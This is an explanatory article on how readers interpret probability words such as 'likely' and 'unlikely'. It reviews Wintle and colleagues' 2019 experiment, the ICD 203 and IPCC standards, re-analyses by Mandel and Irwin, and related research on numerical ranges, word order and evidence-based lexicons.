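# Bonnie Wintle and colleagues on probability words versus numbers

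## Why do probability words cause misunderstanding, and what had been tried before 2019?

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment with 924 people. Readers of intelligence statements understood the official meaning of words such as "likely" much better when a numerical range appeared beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". The range helped only a little when readers had to click or move the mouse to see it. Bonnie Wintle, the first author, was at the University of Melbourne and had earlier co-written *Expert status and performance* (2011), a paper on the judgement of experts, with M. A. Burgman and others.

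A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "unlikely", "almost certainly" or "a good chance", that states how probable something is. Intelligence analysts, doctors and climate scientists rely on verbal probabilities, mostly in place of numbers. But they don't correspond to exact numbers. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 60% chance might write "likely", and a minister might take that to mean about 85% and plan on that basis. Neither would notice the difference, because both are looking at the same word. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to people's naive assumption that others read a phrase as they do, when readings vary greatly from person to person.

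Wintle and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people also attach different numbers to the same word depending on how severe or memorable the outcome is, so readers may assign different probabilities to a "likely" infection and a "likely" death. Even weather forecasters who have learned to pair particular phrases with particular numbers vary in how they translate them when the context changes. Vague words also make a forecaster's record hard to check. If a "likely" event does not happen, nobody can say how wrong the forecast was without knowing what probability the word meant.

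### Kent's list and the official standards

US intelligence officers ran into the problem early. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. According to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in Collins (2018), *How likely is “likely”?*, Kent then asked members of the Board of National Estimates, who were responsible for the estimate, what they had understood by the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

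Kent's remedy was a short list of words with agreed odds, which Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, put to colleagues in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The essay opens with an officer briefing on aerial photographs of an imaginary country. The officer states as plain fact that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, then says that it is "almost certainly" military, then that its owners may possibly turn it into a strategic base. The first statement is knowledge and the other two are judgements of very different strength, and Kent wanted the wording to show the reader which was which. Kent gave each phrase a central figure and a margin, which together come to roughly these ranges:

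- almost certain: 87–99%
- probable: 63–87%
- chances about even: 40–60%
- probably not: 20–40%
- almost certainly not: 2–12%

"Certain" and "impossible" were the ends of Kent's scale, at 100% and 0%. Ho and colleagues point out that the scale has gaps (it has no word for a 15% chance, for example) and that Kent did not base it on any systematic study of how analysts or their readers used the terms.

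In 1964 the CIA surveyed analysts and policy staff about the odds they attached to a long series of expressions, and CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports more agreement than the Yugoslavia story suggests. For "unlikely", the most common answer in both groups was 20%, and about four in five respondents came within ten points of it. For "likely", which has figures only for analysts, the most common answer was 70% and agreement was similar. Respondents agreed less on the hedges "possibly", "could", "might", and "serious possibility" itself, on which only about half came within ten points of the most common answer. The risk of misunderstanding therefore depends a good deal on which words a writer picks, and a restricted list would by itself remove some of the worst.

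Kent's scheme did not catch on. He had divided the profession into "poets", who preferred to express probability in words, and "mathematicians", who preferred odds, and the poets resisted his scheme for decades. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US agencies, later ranked eight terms by likelihood but gave them no numerical values.

The numbers arrived in January 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, then issued a revised Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. It is a standard in the sense that matters here, an official list that pairs probability words with numerical ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out two interchangeable rows of terms:

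| Term | Accepted alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of the two sets, and must add a disclaimer if a report mixes them. Analysts also may not express likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. "Likely" describes the event, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

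The directive appears to be still in force in 2026. The intelligence community's web page *IC Analytic Standards* presents it as current and notes that the director reapproved the standards in June 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks two other directives as withdrawn in January 2025, but not this one. In February 2026 the director of the CIA ordered 19 reports to be retracted or substantively revised, partly because, according to the CIA (2026), they fell short of the agency's and the wider community's tradecraft standards. The directive's status could change, because ODNI's archived page *Intelligence Community Directives* has a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

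Analysts may rarely use the table. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who wrote or edited thousands of assessments remembers only a tiny percentage that followed the ICD 203 scheme. The author wants to replace the seven categories with four broad ones, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The recollection is useful, though it comes from one person. The argument is weaker, because only the two outermost ranges in the table are that narrow, and "likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points.

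When Ho and colleagues compared the American list with the one then in use at Britain's Defence Intelligence, they found different ranges for every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American list and 15–20% on the British one, so the two ranges met only at 20%. Small committees of experts had set the ranges on both lists by fiat, and neither the American nor the British body had tested whether its readers understood the words as defined.

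The best-known standard outside intelligence belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The ICD 203 ranges meet only at their edges, while the IPCC ranges sit inside one another. "More likely than not" is anything above 50%, "likely" anything above 66%, "very likely" anything above 90% and "virtually certain" anything above 99%. "Unlikely" is anything below 33%, "very unlikely" anything below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" anything below 1%. An event with a 95% chance is therefore both "likely" and "very likely". This is logically consistent but easy to misread, because someone who sees "likely" in a report that also uses "very likely" will tend to assume that the author meant to exclude the stronger term, and so will read 66–90% where the IPCC intends 66–100%. The two standards also set different thresholds for "likely",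 so a 60% chance is high enough for a US intelligence analyst to use the word but too low for a climate scientist following the IPCC.

### The climate experiments

A standard for probability words works only if readers consult it or already share it. The table defining the words is usually in an appendix or behind a link, so readers have to look for it. David Budescu and colleagues ran a series of experiments on IPCC reports to test what happens then, and Wintle's team set out to extend those experiments.

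The experiment closest to Wintle's dates from 2014. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, for example one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. One group could click through to the IPCC table, while the other saw the range in brackets within the sentence. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the authors meant, along with a single best estimate of the intended probability.

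Budescu's team then scored how much each participant's range overlapped the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) explain in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that, in this version of percentage overlap, a range wholly outside the official one scored 0% and a range wholly inside it scored 100%. The mean was 18.5% for the group with the linked table and 33.6% for the group with numbers in the text. Best estimates showed the same pattern, with 27% inside the official range in the first group and 40% in the second.

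The table did poorly partly because participants opened the link to it only about one time in eight, according to Wintle and colleagues. In an earlier experiment by the same team, from 2012, which also included a control group with no guidance, the table brought no improvement. The share of best estimates within the official range was 21% with no guidance, 19% with the table available and 30% with brackets.

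In 2014, printing the IPCC's numerical range in brackets beside the probability word nearly doubled the overlap between that range and readers' interpretations, but only to a third. Most readers still gave ranges that lay largely outside the printed one. Budescu and colleagues offered several explanations, including the vagueness of the words and motivated reasoning, in which people interpret an ambiguous statement to fit what they already believe. Interpretations varied with participants' ideology and beliefs about climate change, which supports the second explanation. The IPCC's open-ended ranges may also have contributed. Harris and colleagues, whose work Wintle's team cites, found that people read "likely" as closer to the middle of the scale when it was defined as "> 66%" than when it was defined as "66–100%".

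The low scores in the climate results might reflect a general problem with probability words, or they might owe much to a politically charged subject and a confusing table. ICD 203 offered a way to separate these explanations, because its ranges do not overlap and its statements concern foreign affairs instead of climate. No one had yet tested it, and in 2015 Ho and colleagues described the effectiveness of its new ranges as unknown. They proposed rewriting the lists around the numbers that readers already attach to the words, an approach they call an evidence-based lexicon.

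### Why organisations kept to words

Even if numbers in the text help, organisations leave them out, partly from habit. Officials and scholars have also given reasons for omitting them.

The most common objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. A figure of 70% looks calculated, but it may be one analyst's judgement from patchy reports. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" argument and quote a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, whose writers declined to assign numbers because these "would imply more rigor than we intend". On 5 January 2015, three days after the Director of National Intelligence signed ICD 203 with its table of percentages, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in a memorandum that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products.

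A second reason for using words is that people find them more natural to write and read. Some scholars hold that analysts think about uncertainty in words, so asking them for numbers is like asking them to work in a second language. A less flattering motive is to avoid scrutiny. Ho and colleagues mention this in connection with the law, where a number such as 90% for "reasonable doubt" could impose more accountability and expose errors of judgement.

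A vague word hides uncertainty without reducing it, which is the weakness of the false-precision argument. Friedman and colleagues give the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who in 2009 recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best prospect may still be a poor one, and President Obama could not tell from the phrase whether it was. Friedman and colleagues also tested the objections in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who receive them should become readier to act and less interested in further information. Instead, they became less ready to act and more interested in further information. The results gave more support to the second-language worry. When participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers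 worsened their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The participants were answering a survey, not making decisions with lives at stake, but the results suggest that the danger lies more in writing the numbers than in reading them. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct this.

From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes promoted the use of numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit. Analysts put a figure from 0/10 to 10/10 beside each probability word. For example, a report might say it was "very unlikely (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. According to the summary by Wintle and colleagues, members of the unit resisted at first. They disliked percentages most, because these might suggest that someone had measured or calculated the result scientifically. They got used to the practice over time, and Barnes reported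 that it drew more attention to the analysts' judgements and made their uncertainty more visible. This evidence comes from a single unit, described by the person who championed the change, and it shows more about whether analysts will write numbers than whether readers understand them. Still, it counts against the claim that intelligence analysts will not use numbers.

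## Which way of showing the numbers helped readers most?

Readers did best when the range stood right next to the word. Wintle and colleagues gave four groups the same sentences and varied only where the ICD 203 range appeared, if it appeared at all:

- The control group saw the word and no range.
- The table group could click a link that opened the full ICD 203 table in a new tab or window.
- The tooltip group saw a word's range when they held the mouse over it.
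- The brackets group read the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

### The 2019 experiment

The 924 participants came from a pool of 4,122 members of the public who had earlier signed up to hear more about a larger research project, a response rate of 22%. About 53% were from Australia and only 3% from the United States, so they differed greatly from the usual readers of American intelligence reports. Wintle's team reasoned that lay readers' results are still relevant to policymakers, because many policymakers have no training in analytic standards either. People who volunteer for research are probably more careful than most readers, which would raise the scores in every group but shouldn't favour one format over another, because the team assigned people to the formats at random.

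Each participant read eight sentences from recent US intelligence reports, in random order. One stated that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared twice. After each sentence, participants judged what its authors meant by the term, giving a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum between 0 and 100.

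The main score was percentage overlap, which is the number of points shared by the reader's range and the standard's range, divided by the number of points the two ranges cover together. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the standard's range is 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15 and together cover the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the score is 10/19, or 52.6%. A reader whose range matched the standard's exactly would score 100%.

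The score can also be negative. Suppose another reader takes "likely" to mean 30–50%, when the standard gives 55–80%. The gap between the ranges is 5 points, and the full span from 30 to 80 is 50 points, so the score is −5/50, or −10%. Readers who are badly wrong therefore lower their group's average more than they would with a score of zero.

| Format | Mean overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
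|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% | 59% |
| Table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets doubled the overlap, while the table and the tooltip added only seven or eight points. The order was the same for each of the four words. Best estimates look better than overlap in every row because a reader can get the middle of a range about right and still misjudge its ends.

The table and the tooltip did poorly mostly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of the table group clicked the link, and those who did clicked it for two of the eight sentences on average. In the tooltip group, 46% reported using the feature, typically for four or five sentences. Wintle and colleagues had already added instructions pointing out the tooltip, because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it. Participants had also just been asked what the authors meant, so they had more reason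 to look than someone skimming a report at work.

Even people who used the aids averaged only 44% overlap with the table and 49% with the tooltip, but those averages include sentences for which they didn't look anything up. If tooltip users scored 32% on those sentences, as the control group did, they must have scored about 62% on the others, which is close to the 66% for brackets. This rough calculation relies on people's memory of how often they used the tooltip, and those who chose to use it may have been better readers. But it suggests that a range in a tooltip is nearly as useful as one in brackets once somebody sees it.

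People who were better with numbers also agreed more with the standard. Wintle's team measured numeracy with five test questions, and its correlation with overlap was 0.25 among the three groups that had some access to the ranges. That is a real tendency, but with many exceptions. Because the calculation left out the control group, we can't tell whether numerate people understand the words better or just make better use of the ranges. Older participants did slightly worse. Gender, education and country made no detectable difference. The country result is mildly reassuring given how few Americans took part, but they made up only 3% of the sample, which is fewer than 30 people.

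### Does the score punish precision?

The brackets group saw the official range and still averaged 66%. Some of them must have ignored or doubted the range, because 18% of their best estimates fell outside it, but part of the shortfall comes from the scoring.

Mandel and Irwin give the example of a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75%. That answer lies entirely within the standard's range of 55–80%, but it scores only 60% because it covers 15 of the range's 25 percentage points. They consider this unfair. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability is somewhere between 55% and 80%, not that it fills the whole range, and decision-makers tend to value a more precise answer.

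Their alternative is the share of the reader's own range that lies inside the standard's. The reader who answered 60–75% now gets 100%. The reader who answered 1–15% for "very unlikely" gave a range 14 points wide, and 10 of those points lie within 5–20%, so that score rises from 52.6% to 10/14, or 71%. (The formula printed in the article seems to have a sign error. Taken literally, it would still mark down the 60–75% reader, which defeats the purpose.)

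The new score is lenient because it gives full marks to someone who thinks "likely" means exactly 56%, even though an analyst may use the word for a 79% chance. The original score is a better test of whether readers know the full range of probabilities a word covers, while the new score is a better test of whether their interpretations fall within that range. Mandel and Irwin worried that defenders of current practice in the intelligence agencies would cite the original score's harshness to dismiss the findings, but they do not call that score wrong.

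Mandel and Irwin also objected to how Wintle's team treated missing answers, which made up 13% of the total. When a participant gave a maximum but no minimum for "unlikely" or "very unlikely", the team entered 0 as the minimum. The team assumed that the participant wanted 0 and had not realised that the slider, which started there, had to be moved to record an answer. This step is in the team's code but not in the article. Mandel and Irwin replied that nobody can know how many answers were missing for this reason, and that maximums were also missing more often for the two "unlikely" terms. They did not fill in the missing answers.

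That was the cautious choice, but the original assumption is probably right in many cases. Minimums were missing from 24% of answers for "very unlikely" and 11% for "very likely", while maximums were missing from 12% and 11%. The slider's starting position would explain why the difference was much larger for minimums.

Other participants gave answers in an impossible order, such as a minimum above the maximum. Wintle and colleagues had rearranged these answers, changing 437 values. Mandel and Irwin saw no justification for doing this without knowing why the answers were out of order, and they dropped the 190 cases in which the minimum exceeded the maximum.

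With the new score and the stricter rules, mean overlap was 51% for the control group, 60% for the table, 60% for the tooltip and 82% for brackets. Every figure rose, but the lead of brackets over the control group changed little, from 34 points to 31. The published test statistics imply that, under the stricter rules, only 478 of the 924 participants had answers complete enough for this comparison. Still, brackets led by about the same margin under two quite different ways of cleaning and scoring the data, so the result doesn't depend on the choices that Mandel and Irwin criticised.

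The re-analysis can also be compared more fairly with the 2014 climate experiment, which used a similar score. With numbers in brackets, the overlap was only about a third in that experiment, against 82% in this one. So the brackets format can work much better than it did with the IPCC's sentences. Wintle and colleagues partly credit the ICD 203 table, which is less confusing. The subject may matter too. Unlike Budescu's team, they found no link between participants' politics and their best estimates, but they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, and nothing about foreign policy.

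### Numbers without the word

If it is mainly the range that helps readers, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with NATO's standard, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They analysed the answers of 1,202 people from the United States and Canada, recruited through an online panel that pays its members.

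Participants looked at the NATO table, then read about a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians and a senior analyst's forecast. One group read that it was "likely" that half of the civilians would survive. A second group read the same word followed by "a 60%–90% chance", and a third, the numbers-only group, read just the range. Other participants saw "unlikely" or 10–40% instead, or a forecast that half would die. Everyone then gave a best, lowest and highest estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind. They could look at the table once more before the questions began, but not while answering.

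These are the results for people who had seen the full NATO table, using the more lenient overlap score:

| Format | Mean overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word plus range | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% |

The two formats with numbers worked equally well, and both worked much better than the word alone. A sample of this size could have missed a difference of a few points between them, but there is no sign that the word added anything. Looking at the table again helped people who saw only the word, but they still did worse than people who saw a range in the sentence. Some of the word-only group had seen a version of the table that ranked the terms without giving numbers. Their overlap was lower, at 33%, but their best estimates were not reliably worse.

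The word-only answers were very poor. The median best estimate was at or near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". This is an extreme case of regressive reading, in which people take a word to mean something closer to 50% than the standard intends. Many participants may have used 50% to mean "I don't know". In the word-only group, 23% answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw the word and range and 2.6% of those who saw the range alone. About one in nine of the word-only group gave around 50% for their best, lowest and highest estimates. These people were no less numerate than the rest of the group, but Mandel and Irwin suspect that they cannot translate probability words into numbers at all.

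The test sentence may have made the word-only group less accurate. It forecast that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, and readers who saw no other figure could have answered 50% because of that word. The control group in the 2019 experiment had no table, yet 59% of their best estimates fell inside the official ranges, which are narrower than NATO's. The NATO experiment may therefore exaggerate how badly people read words on their own. It is still good evidence on the main point. The formats with numbers did better even when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, and the comparison between the word plus range and the range alone doesn't involve the word-only group.

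In the NATO experiment, agreement with the standard again rose with numeracy, with correlations of about 0.2, and with verbal reasoning. So less numerate readers have trouble with official probability words too. This gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by organisations, that words are better because many readers are bad with numbers. Mandel and Irwin would rather organisations put the effort into teaching numeracy.

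Medical researchers have made similar comparisons, because leaflets in Europe describe side effects with words such as "common" and "rare". According to the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, patients taking statins put the chance of a "common" side effect at 34% on average, but at 8% when they saw the numerical equivalent. It is less clear whether a word does harm when it appears with the number. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risks much more when a word accompanied the number. But *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* lists two studies that compared words plus numbers with numbers alone. One had mixed results, and the other found no difference.

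### What does the bracketed range refer to?

Readers can get high agreement scores and still misunderstand the range. Suppose an analyst writes that an attack in the next week is "likely (55–80%)". The range defines the word "likely" and would be the same wherever the word was used. Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader could easily take it for the analyst's own uncertainty about this attack, as if the analyst had concluded from the evidence that the chance was between 55% and 80%.

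The analyst may have had a different range in mind, such as 75–85%. No single ICD 203 term fits that range, because it straddles "likely" and "very likely". Mandel and Irwin expect that most analysts would choose "likely", since other research has found intelligence analysts underconfident in their forecasts. The reader would then see 55–80% and could reasonably conclude that the analyst thought a 60% chance quite possible.

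These experiments didn't measure how often readers mistake 55–80%, the range that defines "likely", for the analyst's own estimate. The overlap scores can't be used to detect it either, because readers who make this mistake will repeat the figures back and score 100%, just like readers who know the range is a definition.

Mandel and Irwin would drop the word, so that the analyst could write "a 75–85% chance" and the range would give only the analyst's estimate. This seems sensible, but their experiment doesn't quite test it, because the numbers-only group saw NATO's standard ranges rather than ranges an analyst had chosen for the case. Budescu and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy, which is to keep the word and narrow the range within its official limits to suit the event. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) report this suggestion in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific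 Assessments*, their advice for the European Food Safety Authority. It would help when the analyst's range fits inside one category, which 75–85% does not.

Another option is to give a single percentage with "about" before it. In focus groups for the same authority, five of the seven members of the public preferred this, two preferred words, and none chose a range. The sample was tiny, and these preferences don't show how well people understood each format.

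### Word first or number first

Organisations that keep both the word and the number also have to decide which comes first. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, found that the order changes how people read the statement. They showed people a range of outcomes and asked them to name an "unlikely" one, rather than translate the word. In an invented example, a chart shows the heights of past floods, none of them above five metres. Many people asked for an "unlikely" height would say six metres, as if "unlikely" meant "won't happen".

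In four experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found this preference for extreme outcomes when people saw the word alone or followed by a number, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when the number came first. According to Hart and colleagues' summary, answers to "20% chance (unlikely)" were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct value, and readers seemed to give most weight to whichever part they read first. People who saw only the number did not show the preference either, but most of them gave answers below the correct value. The findings matter most for less numerate readers.

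This complicates the case for brackets, because the format that worked best in 2019 puts the word first. A reader might correctly report that "unlikely (20–45%)" means between 20% and 45%, and still expect the event not to happen. However, in *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, which used the same method, people who saw the word and the number together made more accurate estimates than people who saw only the number, though they again favoured extreme outcomes.

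Jenkins and colleagues recommend putting the number first. Neither Wintle's team nor Mandel and Irwin tested that format, so their experiments cannot show whether "a 55–80% chance (likely)" would help readers of intelligence reports more than "likely (55–80%)".

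## What numbers do people attach to the words?

Without a table to consult, people still give the seven ICD 203 terms numbers that correspond reasonably well to the official ranges. After the main experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked participants questions such as "To you, what does the probability phrase 'almost no chance' mean?" Participants again gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum, but these were context-free judgements: they saw only the term, with no sentence around it and no range beside it.

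The article reports 809 participants for this part of the study in its methods section but 924 in its results. The main experiment had 924, so 809 is probably right. Three of the four groups had just had access to some official ranges and might have repeated them from memory. Wintle's team checked for this and found no reliable difference between these groups' best estimates and the control group's.

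People's readings of "roughly even chance" matched the official standard almost perfectly, but they put "almost no chance" higher than the official 1–5% and "almost certain" lower than the official 95–99%. This is partly because a reader who misjudges "almost no chance" can hardly go below the official range but can go far above it, so mistakes push the average towards the middle.

Readers put "unlikely" and "likely" off the official midpoints the other way, towards the ends of the scale. The mean best estimate for "unlikely" was 29% in the intelligence sentences and 22% for the word alone, while the middle of the official range is 32.5%. For "likely", the means were 73% and 75%, against a midpoint of 67.5%. The article gives this midpoint as 62.5%, which overstates the gap. All four means lie inside the official ranges. Of the four words tested in the main experiment, "unlikely" agreed least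 with the standard.

People also disagreed more about the negative words. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive word makes readers think of reasons why the event would happen, while a negative word only directs attention away from the event. People also notice things that happen more than things that don't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely events. Alternatively, some participants may have reversed the scale, giving 88% for "very unlikely" because they were 88% sure that the event would not happen. If the other answers varied as much as those for "very likely", one reversed answer in twenty would raise the standard deviation from 13 to about 21.

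### The same words in other studies

Very different groups of readers have given similar numbers for "likely". Ho and colleagues tested 27 British intelligence analysts. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), Andreadis, Chan and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patients and other lay people and pooled the results for the most common terms. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), Collins and Mandel asked members of an online panel about an invented stock-market forecast. The last row of the table comes from Budescu's 2012 climate experiment.

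| Readers | Mean for "unlikely" | Mean for "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Public, word alone (2019) | 22% | 75% |
| Public, intelligence sentences (2019) | 29% | 73% |
| British intelligence analysts | 28% | 74% |
| Lay people, health studies pooled | 18% | 72% |
| Online panel, stock forecast | 48% | 63% |
| Public, climate sentences | 44% | 54% |

The numbers for "likely" are very similar in the first four rows, and those for "unlikely" are fairly similar. In the last two rows, both words are much nearer to 50%. Two thirds of the climate participants had access to the IPCC table, which puts "likely" above 66%, but the average for "likely" was still 54%. The stock-forecast participants' answers for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 27 points, so many of them may have been guessing, as in the NATO experiment.

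Individual answers vary widely even where the averages agree. In the health studies that reported individual answers, people put "unlikely" anywhere from 0% to 85%. "Very likely" averaged 84%, with answers from 20% to 100%, and "rare" averaged 10%, with answers from 0% to 80%. The European Commission's guideline for medicine labels uses "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01–0.1% of patients, so the average answer for "rare" was at least 100 times too high by that definition.

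### Turning readings into a standard

An evidence-based lexicon uses interpretations like these to set a numerical range for each word. Wintle's team built one using two methods from Ho and colleagues.

The peak value method uses only people's best estimates. For each word, the researchers count how many people chose each number and plot the counts as a curve. The boundary between neighbouring words, such as "very unlikely" and "unlikely", is the number where their curves cross, which people chose equally often for both words.

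The membership function method also uses the minimum and maximum. It gives every number a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the word. If a person's minimum is L, best estimate B and maximum U, the score for a number x is:

- (x − L) / (B − L) when x is between L and B
- (U − x) / (U − B) when x is between B and U
- 0 when x is outside the person's range

If someone takes "likely" to mean 55–85%, with a best estimate of 70%, then 70% scores 1. The score falls in a straight line to 0 at 55% and 85%, so 60% and 80% each score a third. Wintle and colleagues average these scores over all participants and set the boundary between two words at the percentage where the words' average scores are equal.

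Both methods gave Wintle's team similar ranges. These were close to ICD 203, but somewhat wider for "roughly even chance" and for the two end terms. Ho and colleagues had earlier built a lexicon from the judgements of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who rated how well each of eleven percentages (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) fitted each phrase. The supplement by Ho and colleagues lists the resulting ranges:

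| Term | ICD 203 | Peak value | Membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 0–15% | 0–10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 15–25% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–45% | 20–40% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 45–60% | 40–50% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% | 60–75% | 50–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–80% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 80–100% | 90–100% |

Ho and colleagues then checked how often the British analysts' readings fell inside each set of ranges. On average, 79% of the readings fell inside the membership function ranges, 58% inside the peak value ranges and 53% inside the ICD 203 ranges.

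The gap comes entirely from the two end terms, so it is a weaker case for rewriting the American standard than it looks. On "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", ICD 203 did at least as well as the membership function ranges. It scored 0% on "remote chance" and 12% on "almost certain", but much of this may be due to the questionnaire. The Canadian analysts could rate only multiples of ten, and the British analysts did a similar task. ICD 203's ranges for the two end terms, 1–5% and 95–99%, contain no multiple of ten, so an analyst who took "remote chance" to mean 2% had almost no way to give an answer that counted as correct. When Ho and colleagues dropped these terms, ICD 203 scored 81% and the new ranges scored 78% and 79%.

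### Should a standard follow common usage?

The case for rewriting the numerical ranges is stronger in climate science. Ho and colleagues built a lexicon from American readers' judgements of probability words presented without context, then tested it on British and Australian readers of IPCC sentences. Between 40% and 50% of the readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about a quarter within the IPCC's own, even though the readers had access to the IPCC table.

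But in one version of that lexicon "likely" runs from 40% to 75%, so an author could call an event "likely" when it will probably not happen. The range starts that low because the list had only four words to cover the whole scale, and none of them meant an even chance. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universal lexicon", because the ranges depend on how many terms are on the list and whether it has words for the middle and the ends.

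Wintle and colleagues are cautious about basing standards on what many readers think the words mean, though they call the idea "tempting". It assumes that people know how they use the words. It would also build into the standard readers' tendency to interpret the most extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, and leave writers without a word for very small probabilities. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for narrow ranges such as 0–5%, even if readers interpret them differently at first. Adding more words has a drawback, because people may struggle to remember or tell apart more than seven. When asked to produce probability words themselves, people usually come up with only five or six.

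A new range can fit the average reader, but it can't make readers agree. If one person takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 60%, no useful range suits both. At least half of the best estimates still fell outside the climate lexicon's ranges. With the ICD 203 ranges in brackets, 82% of best estimates fell inside them, without any change to the standard. Refitting is worthwhile where official and ordinary meanings are far apart, as with the IPCC's terms, but it would improve ICD 203 much less.

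### How the event changes the reading

A lexicon built from words in isolation may also fail when those words are used in a sentence. Harris and Corner (2011) found a severity effect, in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome was very bad than when it was more neutral. Politeness is one possible cause. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes research on doctors who say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. A patient who expects doctors to soften bad news this way has good reason to read "possibly" as a higher probability.

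The pooled health studies weakly suggest the opposite. On average, readers took "rare" to mean 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, and "common" to mean 43% and 50%. Each average comes from only three studies, and the difference for "rare" could easily be chance. Readers may also have assumed that medicines on sale seldom cause serious harm, which would lower their estimates for severe side effects. People tend to read a word as a higher probability when they think the event is common in general. It is therefore hard to correct for severity with a fixed adjustment, and Ho and colleagues recommend a separate lexicon for each field.

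### The advice inside a word

Two phrases can stand for the same number and still lead to different decisions. Teigen explains this by directionality, meaning that some phrases, such as "possible" and "likely", draw attention to the event happening, while others, such as "doubtful" and "uncertain", draw attention to it not happening. For example, people asked why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning mention the player's strengths, but when asked why the win is "uncertain", they mention the opponent's.

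In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, participants advised a patient who was considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Among participants who saw a numerical probability instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

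Collins and Mandel studied how this affects a forecaster's reputation. Their participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, read that a financial adviser had called a substantial rise in a stock "unlikely" or "likely", or had given a percentage instead (20% or 25% for the low forecast, 70% or 75% for the high one). They then imagined acting on the forecast and learned what the stock had done. If it rose after a low forecast, the adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than the one who had given a number. If it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more. For the high forecasts, the format made no difference.

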